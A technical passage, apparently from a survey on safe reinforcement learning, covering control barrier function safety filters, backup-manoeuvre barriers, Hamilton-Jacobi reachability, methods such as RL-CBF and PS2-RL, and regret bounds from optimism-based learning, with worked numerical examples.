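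With added noise of σ = 0.01, the margin for n = 1, H = 200 and δ = 0.01 is 0.0445, and the condition becomes 0.2 − 0.1u ≥ 0.1445. The filter reduces the speed to 0.555 metres per second, but would leave a proposed speed of 0.5 unchanged. At the wall, where h = 0, it would make the trolley back away at at least 0.445 metres per second.

The example also shows a drawback of a small η. If the policy keeps pushing towards the wall, the trolley settles on average where the required inward push exactly cancels the permitted approach, at h = m/η. That is 9 centimetres from the wall with η = 0.5 and 45 centimetres with η = 0.1. With noise, the seemingly cautious choice of a small η therefore puts nearly half of this track out of reach.

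A filter that looks only at the next step can also leave a machine stuck. Suppose a robot's policy always steers it straight toward a goal on the far side of a long wall. The filter removes the part of the motion that points into the wall, so the robot slides along the wall to the point nearest the goal and stops there, safe but unable to reach the goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) addresses these unintended stable resting points.

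### When the obvious h is not valid

The filter guarantees safety only if the program has a solution at every state the system can reach, and a function that only encodes the safety limit often doesn't ensure this. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023) distinguishes the states that satisfy the limit from the smaller set in which a machine with limited inputs can stay. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls finding such sets perhaps the most fundamental challenge in this kind of control. Systematic methods exist for systems with unlimited inputs, but the inputs from real motors and brakes are limited.

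If the program has no solution, the engineer can let the filter miss the condition by some amount s, with a heavy penalty on s. The machine then always receives an input, but the guarantee weakens. If the shortfall never exceeds s, h can fall no lower than −s/η, where the increase the condition requires is exactly s. For s = 0.01, this limit is −0.02 when η = 0.5 and −0.1 when η = 0.1.

Another difficulty arises when the input affects h only indirectly. The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the input appears. For the pendulum with h = 1 − θ, the first derivative is −ω, which contains no torque, so a filter that uses only dh/dt cannot determine which torques are safe. Torque affects the angle by changing the speed, so it first appears in the second derivative, and the relative degree is two.

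Exponential barrier functions, which Ames and colleagues cover in their 2019 survey, deal with this by building a second barrier from the first:

ν = dh/dt + p₁h = −ω + p₁(1 − θ)

The condition ν ≥ 0 limits the outward speed to at most p₁ times the remaining distance. The derivative of ν does contain the torque, so the filter enforces dν/dt ≥ −p₂ν. If p₁ and p₂ are positive and both ν and h start out nonnegative, this constraint keeps ν nonnegative, which in turn keeps h nonnegative.

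The pendulum in the earlier example leans 0.9 radians and moves outward at 2 radians per second. For ν to start nonnegative, p₁ must be at least 20. With p₁ = 20, ν is zero, and the condition requires a deceleration of p₁ω = 40 radians per second squared. The real motor can supply only about 33.5 after overcoming gravity, so the program has no solution, even though full torque would stop the pendulum within its limit. A larger p₁ can make the program solvable at this state, but it also admits faster states from which the motor could never stop the pendulum. Exponential barriers therefore solve the problem of relative degree but not that of input limits.

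Sometimes a better choice of h makes the input appear in its first derivative. For adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the car ahead, v is the follower's speed and τ is the minimum time gap. Braking changes v directly, so the relative degree is one. But this h does not account for how hard the car can brake. With τ = 1.5 seconds, a car approaching a stationary one at 30 metres per second reaches the boundary 45 metres away. There, the barrier condition requires braking at 20 metres per second squared, about twice what ordinary tyres can deliver.

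### Barriers from backup manoeuvres

The limits of the brakes can be built into h by asking what would happen if the driver braked now. In the construction that the 2019 survey describes, the engineer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and defines h(x) as the smallest safety margin that would occur if the machine began the manoeuvre at x and continued it for ever. For a car that can brake at a metres per second squared and faces a stationary obstacle, the smallest margin is the distance left after stopping:

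h = D − v²/(2a)

With a = 8, a car at 30 metres per second needs 56 metres to stop. At a distance of 45 metres, h is about −11, so this barrier excludes a state that the time-gap barrier allowed. Maximum braking keeps h exactly constant, so a car on the boundary of this barrier's safe set can always brake hard enough to stay in the set.

Few machines have such a simple formula. Singletary and colleagues instead simulate the manoeuvre for a limited time, T, at every step of operation. They start from a small backup set, verified by hand, in which the manoeuvre keeps the machine safe indefinitely. A state belongs to a much larger safe set if the simulated manoeuvre respects every limit for T seconds and ends in the backup set. This larger set is control invariant because, from any state in it, the manoeuvre takes the machine safely to the backup set and keeps it safe there.

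A quadratic program also needs the slope of h, which means calculating how the simulated run would change if its starting state changed slightly. This takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables. Singletary and colleagues avoid this calculation by mixing the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre's command. The manoeuvre's share is e^(−βh), where β is a tuning constant, so it is almost zero deep inside the safe set and reaches one at the boundary. This may alter the pilot's command more than the quadratic program would, but the proof of forward invariance still holds.

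The method was tested in September 2024 on a modified F-16 fighter, using a model with eight state variables. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. During the flights, a human pilot tried to fly below an altitude floor, above an altitude ceiling and outside a permitted area. The system completed all 14 test points and kept the aircraft within those limits every time.

The system let the aircraft slightly exceed its acceleration limit. The engineers had capped the commanded load at 4 g and modelled the aircraft's response as a simple lag, but the real actuators were more complicated, and the measured load overshot by fractions of a g. Model error broke a guarantee that was correct for the model. The system also intervened relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. More forceful intervention could reduce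 the bobbing, but it would leave the pilot with less control.

The set depends heavily on the manoeuvre, since a state counts as safe only if that manoeuvre can save the machine. Rabiee and Safari use several backup policies and accept a state if any one of them works. They then train a neural network as another backup policy to enlarge the set. A poor network adds few states, but it does not make the set unsafe, because every state must still pass the simulated test.

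Another approach searches for h directly among polynomials. If the dynamics, the limits and a backup policy are all polynomials, the engineer can write the barrier conditions as requirements that certain polynomials are never negative. A computer proves that a polynomial is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares. Some of the unknowns multiply each other, which makes them hard to solve for together, so programs usually fix one group while solving for the other, then swap. Researchers have found barriers for cruise control and lane keeping this way.

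Designing a barrier by hand takes considerable knowledge of the machine, and designers do not know in advance how large a safe set is possible. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, give these as reasons for learning barriers from data. A learned function still has to satisfy the barrier condition at every state in its safe set, including states absent from the data.

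### Computing the largest safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability replaces the chosen manoeuvre with the best possible response. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, treat safety as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system within its limits and a disturbance, confined to a known range, tries to push it out. The value V(x) of a state is the smallest safety margin that occurs when both sides play as well as they can. In discrete time it satisfies

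V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of min over disturbances of V(next state) }

A computer starts with V = h and applies this rule repeatedly until the values stop changing. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 then form the largest set in which the controller can guarantee to keep the system. If the real motor's strength were known, the pendulum at 0.9 radians would be in this set, whatever p₁ an engineer chose for an exponential barrier. A learning algorithm may apply any input inside the set and has to use the computed input only at the boundary, so the method restricts learning as little as possible. A barrier filter starts slowing the system earlier and changes the input more gradually.

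The usual computation stores V on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points along each axis, the pendulum needs 10,000 values. Five state variables need ten billion, about 80 gigabytes at ordinary precision, and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at around five variables. The eight-variable F-16 model would need a million times more storage than a five-variable one. Engineers can split some systems into smaller parts and analyse them separately. DeepReach instead trains a neural network to approximate V without a grid, although errors in the network can put unsafe states in the safe set. Fisac and colleagues reduced the size of their problem by modelling a quadrotor as a point mass. Using that simplified analysis, the real aircraft learned to follow a vertical path close to the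 ground without crashing.

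## Combining a learned policy with a safety filter

A safety filter that corrects a learned policy has to predict the next state, but no accurate model is available during learning. Cheng and colleagues addressed this problem with RL-CBF, which later researchers have built on. RL-CBF keeps the nominal model, estimates its error from data, and checks every input against the worst error consistent with the data.

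### From a proposed input to a safe one

At each step the learned policy proposes an input. RL-CBF then estimates the model error at the current state with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements. The designer chooses a kernel, k(x, x′), which sets how closely the error at x should resemble the error at x′. Given measurements y from earlier states, the estimate at x and its variance are

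μ(x) = kᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k

The vector k holds the kernel values between x and the earlier states, the matrix K holds the kernel values among those earlier states, s² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The second formula does not include the measured values y, so the uncertainty at a state depends only on how much data the learner has from similar states. RL-CBF assumes that the true error lies within μ(x) ± cσ(x), where c = 2 corresponds to 95% confidence.

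The filter's quadratic program then looks for the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition for every error in this band. Cheng and colleagues use barriers that are linear in the state, h(x) = p·x + q, because the worst case then has a simple form. Each component of the error sits at whichever end of its band lowers h more, which gives

h(x̂(u)) + p·μ(x) − c|p|·σ(x) ≥ (1 − η) h(x)

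where x̂(u) is the nominal model's prediction and |p| is p with every component made positive.

Suppose the trolley from the earlier example stands 20 centimetres from the wall and η = 0.5. An unnoticed slope carries it 2 centimetres towards the wall at every step. Before collecting data, the designer expects no drift, with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. Each measurement of the drift has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the measurements average 2 centimetres.

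| Measurements at this spot | Estimated drift | Worst drift in the band | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 cm | 6.0 cm | 0.40 m/s |
| 1 | 1.8 cm | 3.7 cm | 0.63 m/s |
| 20 | 2.0 cm | 2.4 cm | 0.76 m/s |
| Drift known exactly | 2.0 cm | 2.0 cm | 0.80 m/s |

The trolley starts out slow and speeds up as the band narrows. Its policy does not have to change for this to happen.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the safe set is forward invariant with probability 1 − δ if the program has a solution at every state in the set. The proof requires the band to contain the error at all the states the machine visits, but a band of two standard deviations gives 95% confidence only at each state separately. Reaching 95% confidence over a whole run requires a wider band and a kernel that suits the true error, because a kernel that is too smooth makes the band too narrow.

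### Feeding corrections back to the policy

A filter added to an ordinary learning algorithm keeps the machine safe but gives the algorithm little guidance. Suppose the trolley's policy proposes 2 metres per second and the filter reduces this to 1. When the algorithm explores by proposing 1.9 or 2.1, the filter reduces those to 1 as well, so the trolley moves at the same speed each time and the algorithm can't tell which proposal is better.

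RL-CBF therefore remembers the correction of −1 and adds it to the policy's output in the next round, before the filter sees the result. The new proposal starts near 1, and a variation to 0.9 now reaches the motor and has an effect that the algorithm can learn from. After k rounds of learning, the input is

uₖ = policy's output + all corrections from rounds 0 to k − 1 + new correction

Computing the middle term exactly would require storing every earlier policy and solving a separate program for each. Cheng and colleagues instead train a second neural network to reproduce the sum. Errors in this network can't make the machine unsafe, because the filter still acts last.

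A proven limit also applies to how much worse one update can make the policy when the learning algorithm is trust region policy optimization. The limit is the product of the size of the policy change, the largest expected gain or loss from using the new policy for one step, and 2γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the per-step discount factor for future rewards. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, 2γ/(1 − γ)² is 19,800, so the limit is informative only for very small updates. It applies to the input before the newest correction, and it may fail once the second network replaces the exact sum.

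### The pendulum and the line of cars

Cheng and colleagues tested RL-CBF on a simulated pendulum whose mass and length were both 1, using a nominal model that set both to 1.4. With the filter, both learning algorithms kept the pendulum within one radian of upright in every episode. At first the pendulum stayed near the edge of that range, because the policy was poor and the filter corrected it only enough to keep the pendulum within the range. By the end of training the filter made no corrections, and the pendulum moved quickly to upright. Without the filter, the same algorithms sometimes found an equally good policy, but more slowly and less reliably.

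The theorem doesn't account for how well the experiment went, because it assumes that the model error depends on the state but not on the input. With the wrong mass and length, the nominal model predicts only 36% of the torque's real effect on the speed, so the error grows with the torque. The program also has no solution when the pendulum is near its limit and moving too fast for the motor to stop it.

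In the second experiment, the learner controlled the fourth of five cars in congested traffic and tried to save fuel. The reward encouraged a gap of 3 metres, and the filter enforced a minimum of 2 metres. The nominal model left out drag, the learner had only a rough model of the neighbouring drivers, and every car's acceleration was noisy. The gap never fell below 2 metres with the filter, whichever of the two learning algorithms was used, while almost all trials without the filter had collisions, even late in training. Trust region policy optimization learned faster with the filter. Deep deterministic policy gradients did not find a good policy with or without it.

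### What a perfect filter costs in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not limit how good a policy can become, although many engineers expect it to. The filter changes an input only if that input could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. The paper treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm needs no information about it.

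The filtered system applies only safe inputs, so no policy can outperform the best safe policy when used with the filter. The best safe policy proposes only safe inputs, which the filter does not change, so it earns the same reward with or without the filter. The best reward achievable with the filter therefore equals that of the best safe policy, and an algorithm that converges to the best policy in ordinary problems of this type will also do so with the filter in place. The result requires bounded rewards, a safe starting state, and a filter that stays fixed during learning.

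RL-CBF's filter does not meet these conditions. It changes as the Gaussian process learns, and its uncertainty band and decay rate η make it reject some safe inputs. If the best position for the trolley is beside the wall and the filter holds it 45 centimetres away, more training will not bring it closer.

Oh and colleagues could only approximate a perfect filter in their experiments, which used a simulated car with more than 40 observed quantities. They trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates whether a state is safe. A filter that used only the network allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two standard unfiltered methods. A second filter simulated the fallback after each proposed input and accepted the input only if the car came safely to rest. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the final rewards matched or exceeded those of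 the unfiltered methods. This filter also made learning substantially faster on a task whose reward encouraged driving fast near a wall, but the gain was smaller on a task with less of that incentive.

### Passing gradients through the filter

Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) object to three features of RL-CBF in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*. Its linear barriers can describe only obstacles with flat sides. Its network that imitates past corrections may be inaccurate. Its learning algorithm does not take the current correction into account, so when the filter brakes sharply, the dynamics appear to jump.

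Their robust barrier layer works in continuous time, where only the slope of h enters the condition, so round obstacles cause no difficulty. A Gaussian process again supplies a band for each component of the model error d, and the corners of these bands form a box D(x). The layer requires

∇h · (F(x) + G(x)u) + min over d in D(x) of ∇h · d ≥ −αh(x)

The expression is linear in d, so it reaches its minimum at a corner of the box. If h is a valid barrier for this condition and the filter runs fast enough, the system stays safe for every error within the box. The proof does not show that the box contains the true error.

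To make the policy aware of the filter, Emam and colleagues differentiate the solution of the quadratic program with respect to the proposed input. The learning algorithm then evaluates the input that the machine will actually apply and adjusts the policy accordingly. For a single active constraint a·u ≥ b without input limits, the derivative is

I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²

This matrix removes the part of any change in the proposal that points directly toward or away from the constraint and keeps the sideways part. A robot heading for an obstacle can therefore learn which way to steer around it. The trolley moves in only one dimension, so its derivative is zero whenever the filter is active, and it learns nothing this way.

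In simulation, the benefit of differentiating through the layer depended on how abruptly the filter acted. The benefit was slight for a wheeled robot among round obstacles. In a car-following task, where the filter could brake or accelerate hard, differentiating through the layer made learning much faster, while training with an ordinary filter produced no useful policy in several of ten runs. All the methods compared had a barrier filter, and none violated safety.

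A policy trained behind a filter can also overfit to the obstacles in its training layout. When Emam and colleagues moved the wheeled robot to 200 new layouts, the policy trained through the layer reached the goal in only 17% of them, compared with 81% for a policy trained without obstacles. The algorithm had learned to assign low value to the places where the training obstacles had stood. Ignoring future corrections when estimating the value of the next state raised the success rate to 63%, while the filter still corrected every input during training.

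### Removing the filter after training

A policy can come to rely on its safety filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) accepts this reliance and uses the same filter during training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary interventions. *FAITH* (2026) also trains through a filter and leaves safety out of the task reward. But a filter needs reliable state estimates and fast computation, which a walking robot may not have.

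In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tried to train a policy that could act safely without a filter. During training, a filter corrects each input, and the reward penalizes proposed inputs that break the barrier condition or differ from the corrected input. They tested this on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, in 1,000 random layouts.

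| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When run without a filter, the policy trained with a filter but no penalty did worse than one trained without a filter. Training gave it no incentive to avoid walls, because the filter always did that. The penalty accounted for most of the success without a filter at run time, since adding a filter during training raised the success rate by less than one percentage point, or about four points when the robot's motion was randomly disturbed. The filter more clearly helped by preventing collisions during training.

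The team then trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot slowed or turned to avoid obstacles even when its velocity command pointed at them, and it climbed indoor and outdoor stairs. It climbed steps 0.3 metres high, on which a robot trained without the barrier terms caught its feet and stumbled. This is the only hardware test among the five main methods in this section, and the robot did not learn during it.

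The accompanying theorem covers a much simpler system, a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity. After t steps of length Δt, with η = αΔt, the filtered point satisfies

h(xₜ) ≥ (1 − η)ᵗ h(x₀) − e/η

where e bounds the error from treating each short step as if h were a straight line. The last term vanishes as the steps get shorter. The theorem does not apply to the humanoid's full dynamics or to a policy running without its filter.

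### Learning the backup manoeuvre

Yun and colleagues keep the filter and try to make it less restrictive. Their method, PS2-RL, extends the barriers built from backup manoeuvres. It first trains a neural network to perform the manoeuvre. The reward is βᴺ, with β just below 1, if the network safely reaches the verified backup set in N steps, and zero if it fails, so the network learns to get there quickly. As in Rabiee and Safari's method, the network itself needs no safety proof. PS2-RL then trains the task policy, passing gradients through the filter much as the robust barrier layer does.

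They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, which had to follow a vertical loop whose top lay above a ceiling at 3 metres. The learned manoeuvre could save the aircraft in 84% of the test states, compared with 60% for one designed by hand. Near the ceiling, the learned manoeuvre succeeded in 69% of states and the hand-designed one in about 36%. The larger safe set cut the typical position error from 1.34 to 0.59 metres, and the aircraft stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 test episodes. CBF-RL, with its filter left on, was also safe every time but had an error of 3.71 metres. Much of that difference may come from the barrier rather than the training method, because CBF-RL's barrier could adjust only the thrust, not the aircraft's rotation.

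Yun and colleagues ran two more tests to separate the filter's effect during training from its effect during use. When they switched the filter off after training, the quadrotor flew above the ceiling in every episode, by about half a metre on average. When they added the filter to a policy trained without it, every episode was safe, but the position error was almost twice that of the policy trained with the filter.

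The safety proof holds for any task policy, trained or untrained, from any state where the backup manoeuvre can keep the system safe. The proof requires exact, deterministic equations of motion, so the method learns to perform a task safely on a machine whose dynamics are already known and does not handle model error. Its optimality result is also narrower than that of Oh and colleagues, because it compares the policy only with others that this backup manoeuvre can certify.

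### Planning with a learned barrier

*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) presents PECTS, which starts with much less knowledge. The learner has only a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, with no nominal model or barrier. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state and its spread, and another to serve as the barrier h. It then uses model predictive control, which plans a sequence of inputs, applies the first and plans again at the next step. The planner samples many sequences and replaces the parts that violate the barrier condition under the learned model.

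The main safety result shows how an accurate enough model would make the real system safe. Suppose the learned model satisfies the barrier condition with a margin of ν to spare. Then the real system satisfies

E[ h(xₜ₊₁) ] ≥ (1 − η) h(xₜ) + ν − L(e₁ + e₂)

where L limits how steep h can be, e₁ bounds the error in the predicted average state, and e₂ bounds how far the model underestimates the spread. If ν is at least L(e₁ + e₂), the stochastic barrier condition holds. Training encourages a positive margin, but nothing in the method measures e₁ or e₂ or proves that ν exceeds them.

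When the condition does hold, Kaypak and colleagues can bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps. For a simulated car, an earlier bound based on Freedman's inequality stayed close to 100%, while theirs was close to zero over 25 steps. Over 40 or 50 steps, their bound rose when the car came near a wall. Fifty steps cover only one second of the 20-second episode. The bound weakens over longer horizons because it multiplies the current value of h by (1 − η) at each step. With their η of 0.05, only 8% of h remains after 50 steps.

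The trained planner was safe in all 6,000 test episodes, across three simulated vehicles and two tasks, which is better than the theory can guarantee. A similar planner without a barrier used a large penalty for states that a classifier labelled unsafe. It was safe in every episode in five of the six settings, but in only 89.5% of episodes in the sixth. The barrier also raised the car's success rate at reaching its goals from 77.4% to 98.0%. These figures are for policies after 500 episodes of training. Early in training, the planner with the barrier sometimes found no sequence that met the barrier condition and switched to a recovery mode without a guarantee.

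The five methods require very different knowledge in advance, which largely determines what their authors can prove.

| Method | Known beforehand | What the safety proof covers | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-CBF | Nominal model and valid linear barrier | The filtered system, if the band contains the error | Simulation |
| Robust barrier layer | Nominal model and valid barrier | The filtered system, if the box contains the error | Simulation |
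| CBF-RL | Barrier and simplified motion model | The simplified model with its filter on | Simulation and humanoid robot |
| PS2-RL | Exact deterministic dynamics | The filtered system, from states the backup can save | Simulation |
| PECTS | Safety labels from a sensor | A limited number of steps, if the margin exceeds the model error | Simulation |

### Safe, but how fast?

A filter's safety proof holds whatever the policy proposes, so the filter can protect a machine starting in the first training episode. For the same reason, the proof does not guarantee good performance. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the fourth car kept its distance throughout training even though the algorithm controlling it never learned to drive well.

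The existing performance results do not fill this gap. The bound for trust region policy optimization limits how much one update can reduce performance but does not guarantee that any update will improve it. Oh and colleagues prove what a learner can eventually achieve but leave the speed of convergence open. Their experiments and those of Emam and colleagues suggest that a filter can speed up or hinder learning, depending on the task and on how the algorithm handles the filter's corrections.

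In RL-CBF, the uncertainty band narrows only around states the system has visited, and nothing directs the policy towards the states where better data would help most. If the policy settles on mediocre behaviour, the model becomes accurate for that behaviour and little else. To encourage exploration, Luo and colleagues add optimism to a barrier condition, which lets them bound the regret. Without such a bound, a filtered policy may earn one unit less reward than the comparator in every episode and never improve. Its regret after N episodes is then N, even if it never violates a safety limit.

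## Regret, and how optimism bounds it when there are no safety constraints

To define regret exactly, write J(π) for the expected total cost of policy π over one episode, πₖ for the policy the learner uses in episode k, and π* for the comparator policy. The cumulative regret is

Regret(N) = Σₖ [ J(πₖ) − J(π*) ], summed over the N episodes

Researchers usually mean this total when they write "regret". If it grows as √N, the average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√N.

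### Counting every episode or only the last policy

Simple regret is J(π̂) − J(π*), where π̂ is the final policy the learner returns. Performance during learning does not count. Sample complexity is the number of episodes a learner needs before π̂ is within ε of the comparator with probability at least 1 − δ. It also depends on the final policy, but it requires choosing ε and δ, while simple regret has no such parameters, as *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) points out.

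In the following example, simple regret is small and cumulative regret is large. An engineer has 1,000 episodes and two controllers, and doesn't know which controller is better. One has an average cost of 10 per episode and the other 11, both with a standard deviation of 5. The engineer tries each controller m times, then uses the one with the lower observed average cost for the remaining episodes.

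| Trials of each controller | Chance of choosing the worse one | Simple regret | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 0.26 | 273 |
| 100 | 7.9% | 0.079 | 163 |
| 500 | 0.08% | 0.0008 | 500 |

After 500 trials of each controller, the engineer will almost certainly choose the better one, but will have used the worse one for half of all episodes, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine.

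*Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that this conflict is general in problems like this one, which have a fixed set of options and no state. The smaller the cumulative regret, the larger the minimum simple regret. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a lower bound on simple regret of exp(−C × cumulative regret) for some constant C. So if a learner's cumulative regret grows only logarithmically, the simple regret of its final choice cannot shrink exponentially fast, as it can for a learner that tries all options equally.

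A bound on cumulative regret also gives a useful final policy. If regret over N episodes is at most c√N, a policy picked at random from the N that the learner used is on average within c/√N of the comparator, so c²/ε² episodes are enough to get within ε. A bound on simple regret cannot be converted into one on cumulative regret in this way. Wendl and colleagues make this objection to ActSafe, an earlier safe exploration method whose guarantee covers simple regret. ActSafe ignores the task reward while it explores, so it may perform poorly until exploration ends.

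### The choice of comparator

Regret is the difference between the learner's performance and a comparator's, so it can be low because the learner is good or because the comparator is bad. Papers on safe learning use different comparators, so their regret bounds are not directly comparable.

Luo and colleagues measure regret against the best policy that satisfies their barrier condition when the model error is known. The decay rate η and the noise margin therefore restrict this policy as well as the learner. In the trolley example, noise and a decay rate of 0.1 kept the trolley about 45 centimetres from the wall. If the task is to get as close to the wall as possible, a learner that stops at 45 centimetres has no regret against the best policy for η = 0.1, but it has regret in every episode against the best policy for η = 0.5, which stops about 9 centimetres from the wall.

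Wendl and colleagues measure regret against the best policy whose expected safety cost stays within a budget, as do the papers on constrained Markov decision processes. That policy may occasionally fail badly as long as its average safety cost stays within the budget, so a learner that avoids such failures can have regret because it is safer.

Early regret bounds for constrained linear systems compared the learner with the best safe linear policy, which sets the input in fixed proportion to the state. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, show that this can be a weak benchmark. Take the system xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + εₜ, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the cost per step is x² + 10u². Their safety constraint requires the expected next state to stay within fixed bounds, here −10 and 10. The linear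 policy u = −Kx gives an expected next state of (1 − K)x. Because the noise can make x arbitrarily large, only K = 1 respects the bounds at every state. That policy cancels the whole deviation at every step, which requires large inputs and brings the average cost to 11 per step.

A truncated linear policy uses u = −Kx unless that would take the expected next state past a bound, in which case it chooses u to put the expected next state exactly at the bound. With K = 0.27, its cost is about 3.7 per step, and truncation almost never occurs because it requires x to be more than nine standard deviations from zero. A learner that always used K = 1 would have zero regret against the best safe linear policy, although its cost would be three times as high as necessary. Against the best truncated policy, its regret after 1,000 steps would be about 7,300. Schiffer and Janson use the truncated comparator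 for this reason.

A comparator can also be weak because it minimizes only the next step's cost. *On-the-fly control of unknown nonlinear systems with sublinear regret* (2022) measures regret against such a comparator. A weak motor can raise a hanging pendulum only by first swinging it back and forth, and this comparator may never start the swinging.

### Estimating the model error

Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) proved the regret bound on which Luo and colleagues build, in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*. Their algorithm, LC³, has no safety constraint, and its regret is measured against the best policy in a chosen class Π. They model the entire dynamics with the same weighted sum of r known features, Wφ(x, u), where φ lists the features and W is the unknown n × r matrix of weights. The proof works equally well if the sum describes only the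 model error.

Let y = xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, uₜ) be one measurement of the model error. Before episode k, LC³ fits the weights to all earlier data by ridge regression:

Ŵₖ minimises Σ ‖Wφ(x, u) − y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The term with λ favours small weights and gives the problem a unique solution even when the data leave some weights undetermined. The learner also keeps the matrix

Vₖ = λI + Σ φ(x, u) φ(x, u)ᵀ

which records how much data it has in each direction of feature space. The confidence ellipsoid is the set of all W with

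‖(W − Ŵₖ) Vₖ^½‖² ≤ βₖ

where βₖ is of order σ²(n + log k + log(det Vₖ / det V₀)) and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions with a lot of data and wide elsewhere. Its radius βₖ grows slowly so that the ellipsoid keeps containing the true weights W*. The expected number of episodes in which it fails to contain them is at most one half, however long learning lasts.

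If W and W* both lie in the ellipsoid, their predictions at any state and input differ by at most

2√βₖ · √( φᵀ Vₖ⁻¹ φ )

The second factor measures how unfamiliar the features are, much as σ(x) did for the Gaussian process in RL-CBF. Suppose the two features are the pendulum's lean and its torque, λ = 1, and the learner has 100 measurements at the feature values (1, −1), because its policy always pushes back in proportion to the lean. The factor is then 0.1 at (1, −1), but still 1.4 at (1, 1), where the motor pushes the same way as the lean, because the learner knows almost nothing about what would happen there.

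### Planning with the most favourable model

A learner that always plans with its best estimate Ŵₖ can keep choosing a suboptimal policy. Suppose a wheeled robot knows a route that takes 10 seconds. It estimates that another route, across an untested carpet, takes 12 seconds, with a plausible range of 8 to 16. If the carpet route really takes 9 seconds, the robot never tries it, so it never corrects its estimate and loses a second in every episode.

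LC³ chooses a policy and a model together:

(πₖ, Wₖ) minimise J(π; W) over all policies π in Π and all W in the ellipsoid

Here J(π; W) is the expected cost of π if the weights were W. The robot plans as if the carpet took 8 seconds, so it tries that route. If the true time is 9 seconds, the robot keeps using the carpet. If the true time is 14 seconds, the new data soon push the lower end of the range above 10, and the robot goes back to the known route.

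The proof uses optimism in one inequality. As long as W* is in the ellipsoid, the pair (π*, W*) was among the options, so the minimum cannot exceed its cost: J(πₖ; Wₖ) ≤ J(π*; W*). The regret of episode k is therefore at most

J(πₖ; W*) − J(πₖ; Wₖ)

The bound no longer contains the comparator, only the difference between the actual cost of the learner's policy and the cost the optimistic model predicted for it. A large regret therefore means that the prediction was wrong along the path the machine actually took, which is where the learner has just collected data.

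### From prediction errors to total regret

The next step turns an error in predicted cost into errors in predicting single steps. For any policy π and weights W, Kakade and colleagues prove that

J(π; W*) − J(π; W) ≤ √(H·M) · √( E Σₜ min{ ‖(W* − W)φ(xₜ, uₜ)‖² / σ², 1 } )

where M is the mean squared total cost of an episode and the expectation is over runs of the true system. The noise makes this possible. If two models predict next states that differ by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the two clouds of possible next states overlap so heavily that the expected future cost can differ by at most a tenth of its root mean square. The proof adds up such differences over the H steps. It does not need the dynamics to be smooth, so they may include jumps, for example when a foot hits the ground.

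Dividing by σ makes the bound larger as the noise gets smaller, but the regression also becomes more accurate at the same rate, because βₖ is proportional to σ². These two effects cancel, so σ appears in the final result only inside a logarithm.

Define the unfamiliarity of episode k as

Uₖ = min{ Σₜ φₜᵀ Vₖ⁻¹ φₜ, 1 }, summed over the H steps of the episode

Combining the last two bounds, the regret of episode k is at most

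√( H·M·(4βₖ/σ² + H) ) · √( E[Uₖ] )

The proof now needs to show that a machine cannot keep finding unfamiliar situations for ever. The determinant of Vₖ grows as the ellipsoid shrinks, and each episode multiplies it by at least 1 + Σₜ φₜᵀVₖ⁻¹φₜ. If no feature vector is longer than B, the determinant cannot grow faster than a power of N, and taking logarithms gives

Σₖ Uₖ ≤ 2 log( det V_N / det V₀ ) ≤ 2r log( 1 + NHB²/(rλ) )

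This result is called the elliptical potential lemma. In the simplest case, with one constant feature, one step per episode and λ = 1, Uₖ is 1/k. The sum of the Uₖ is then 7.5 after a thousand episodes and only 14.4 after a million.

Regret depends on the square roots of these terms. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, Σₖ √Uₖ ≤ √(N · Σₖ Uₖ). Since Σₖ Uₖ grows logarithmically, total regret grows at most as √N, up to logarithmic factors. In the simple case, √(N · Σₖ Uₖ) is about 87 after a thousand episodes and 3,800 after a million, so the average per episode falls from 0.087 to 0.0038.

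### The theorem and its assumptions

The complete theorem assumes the following:

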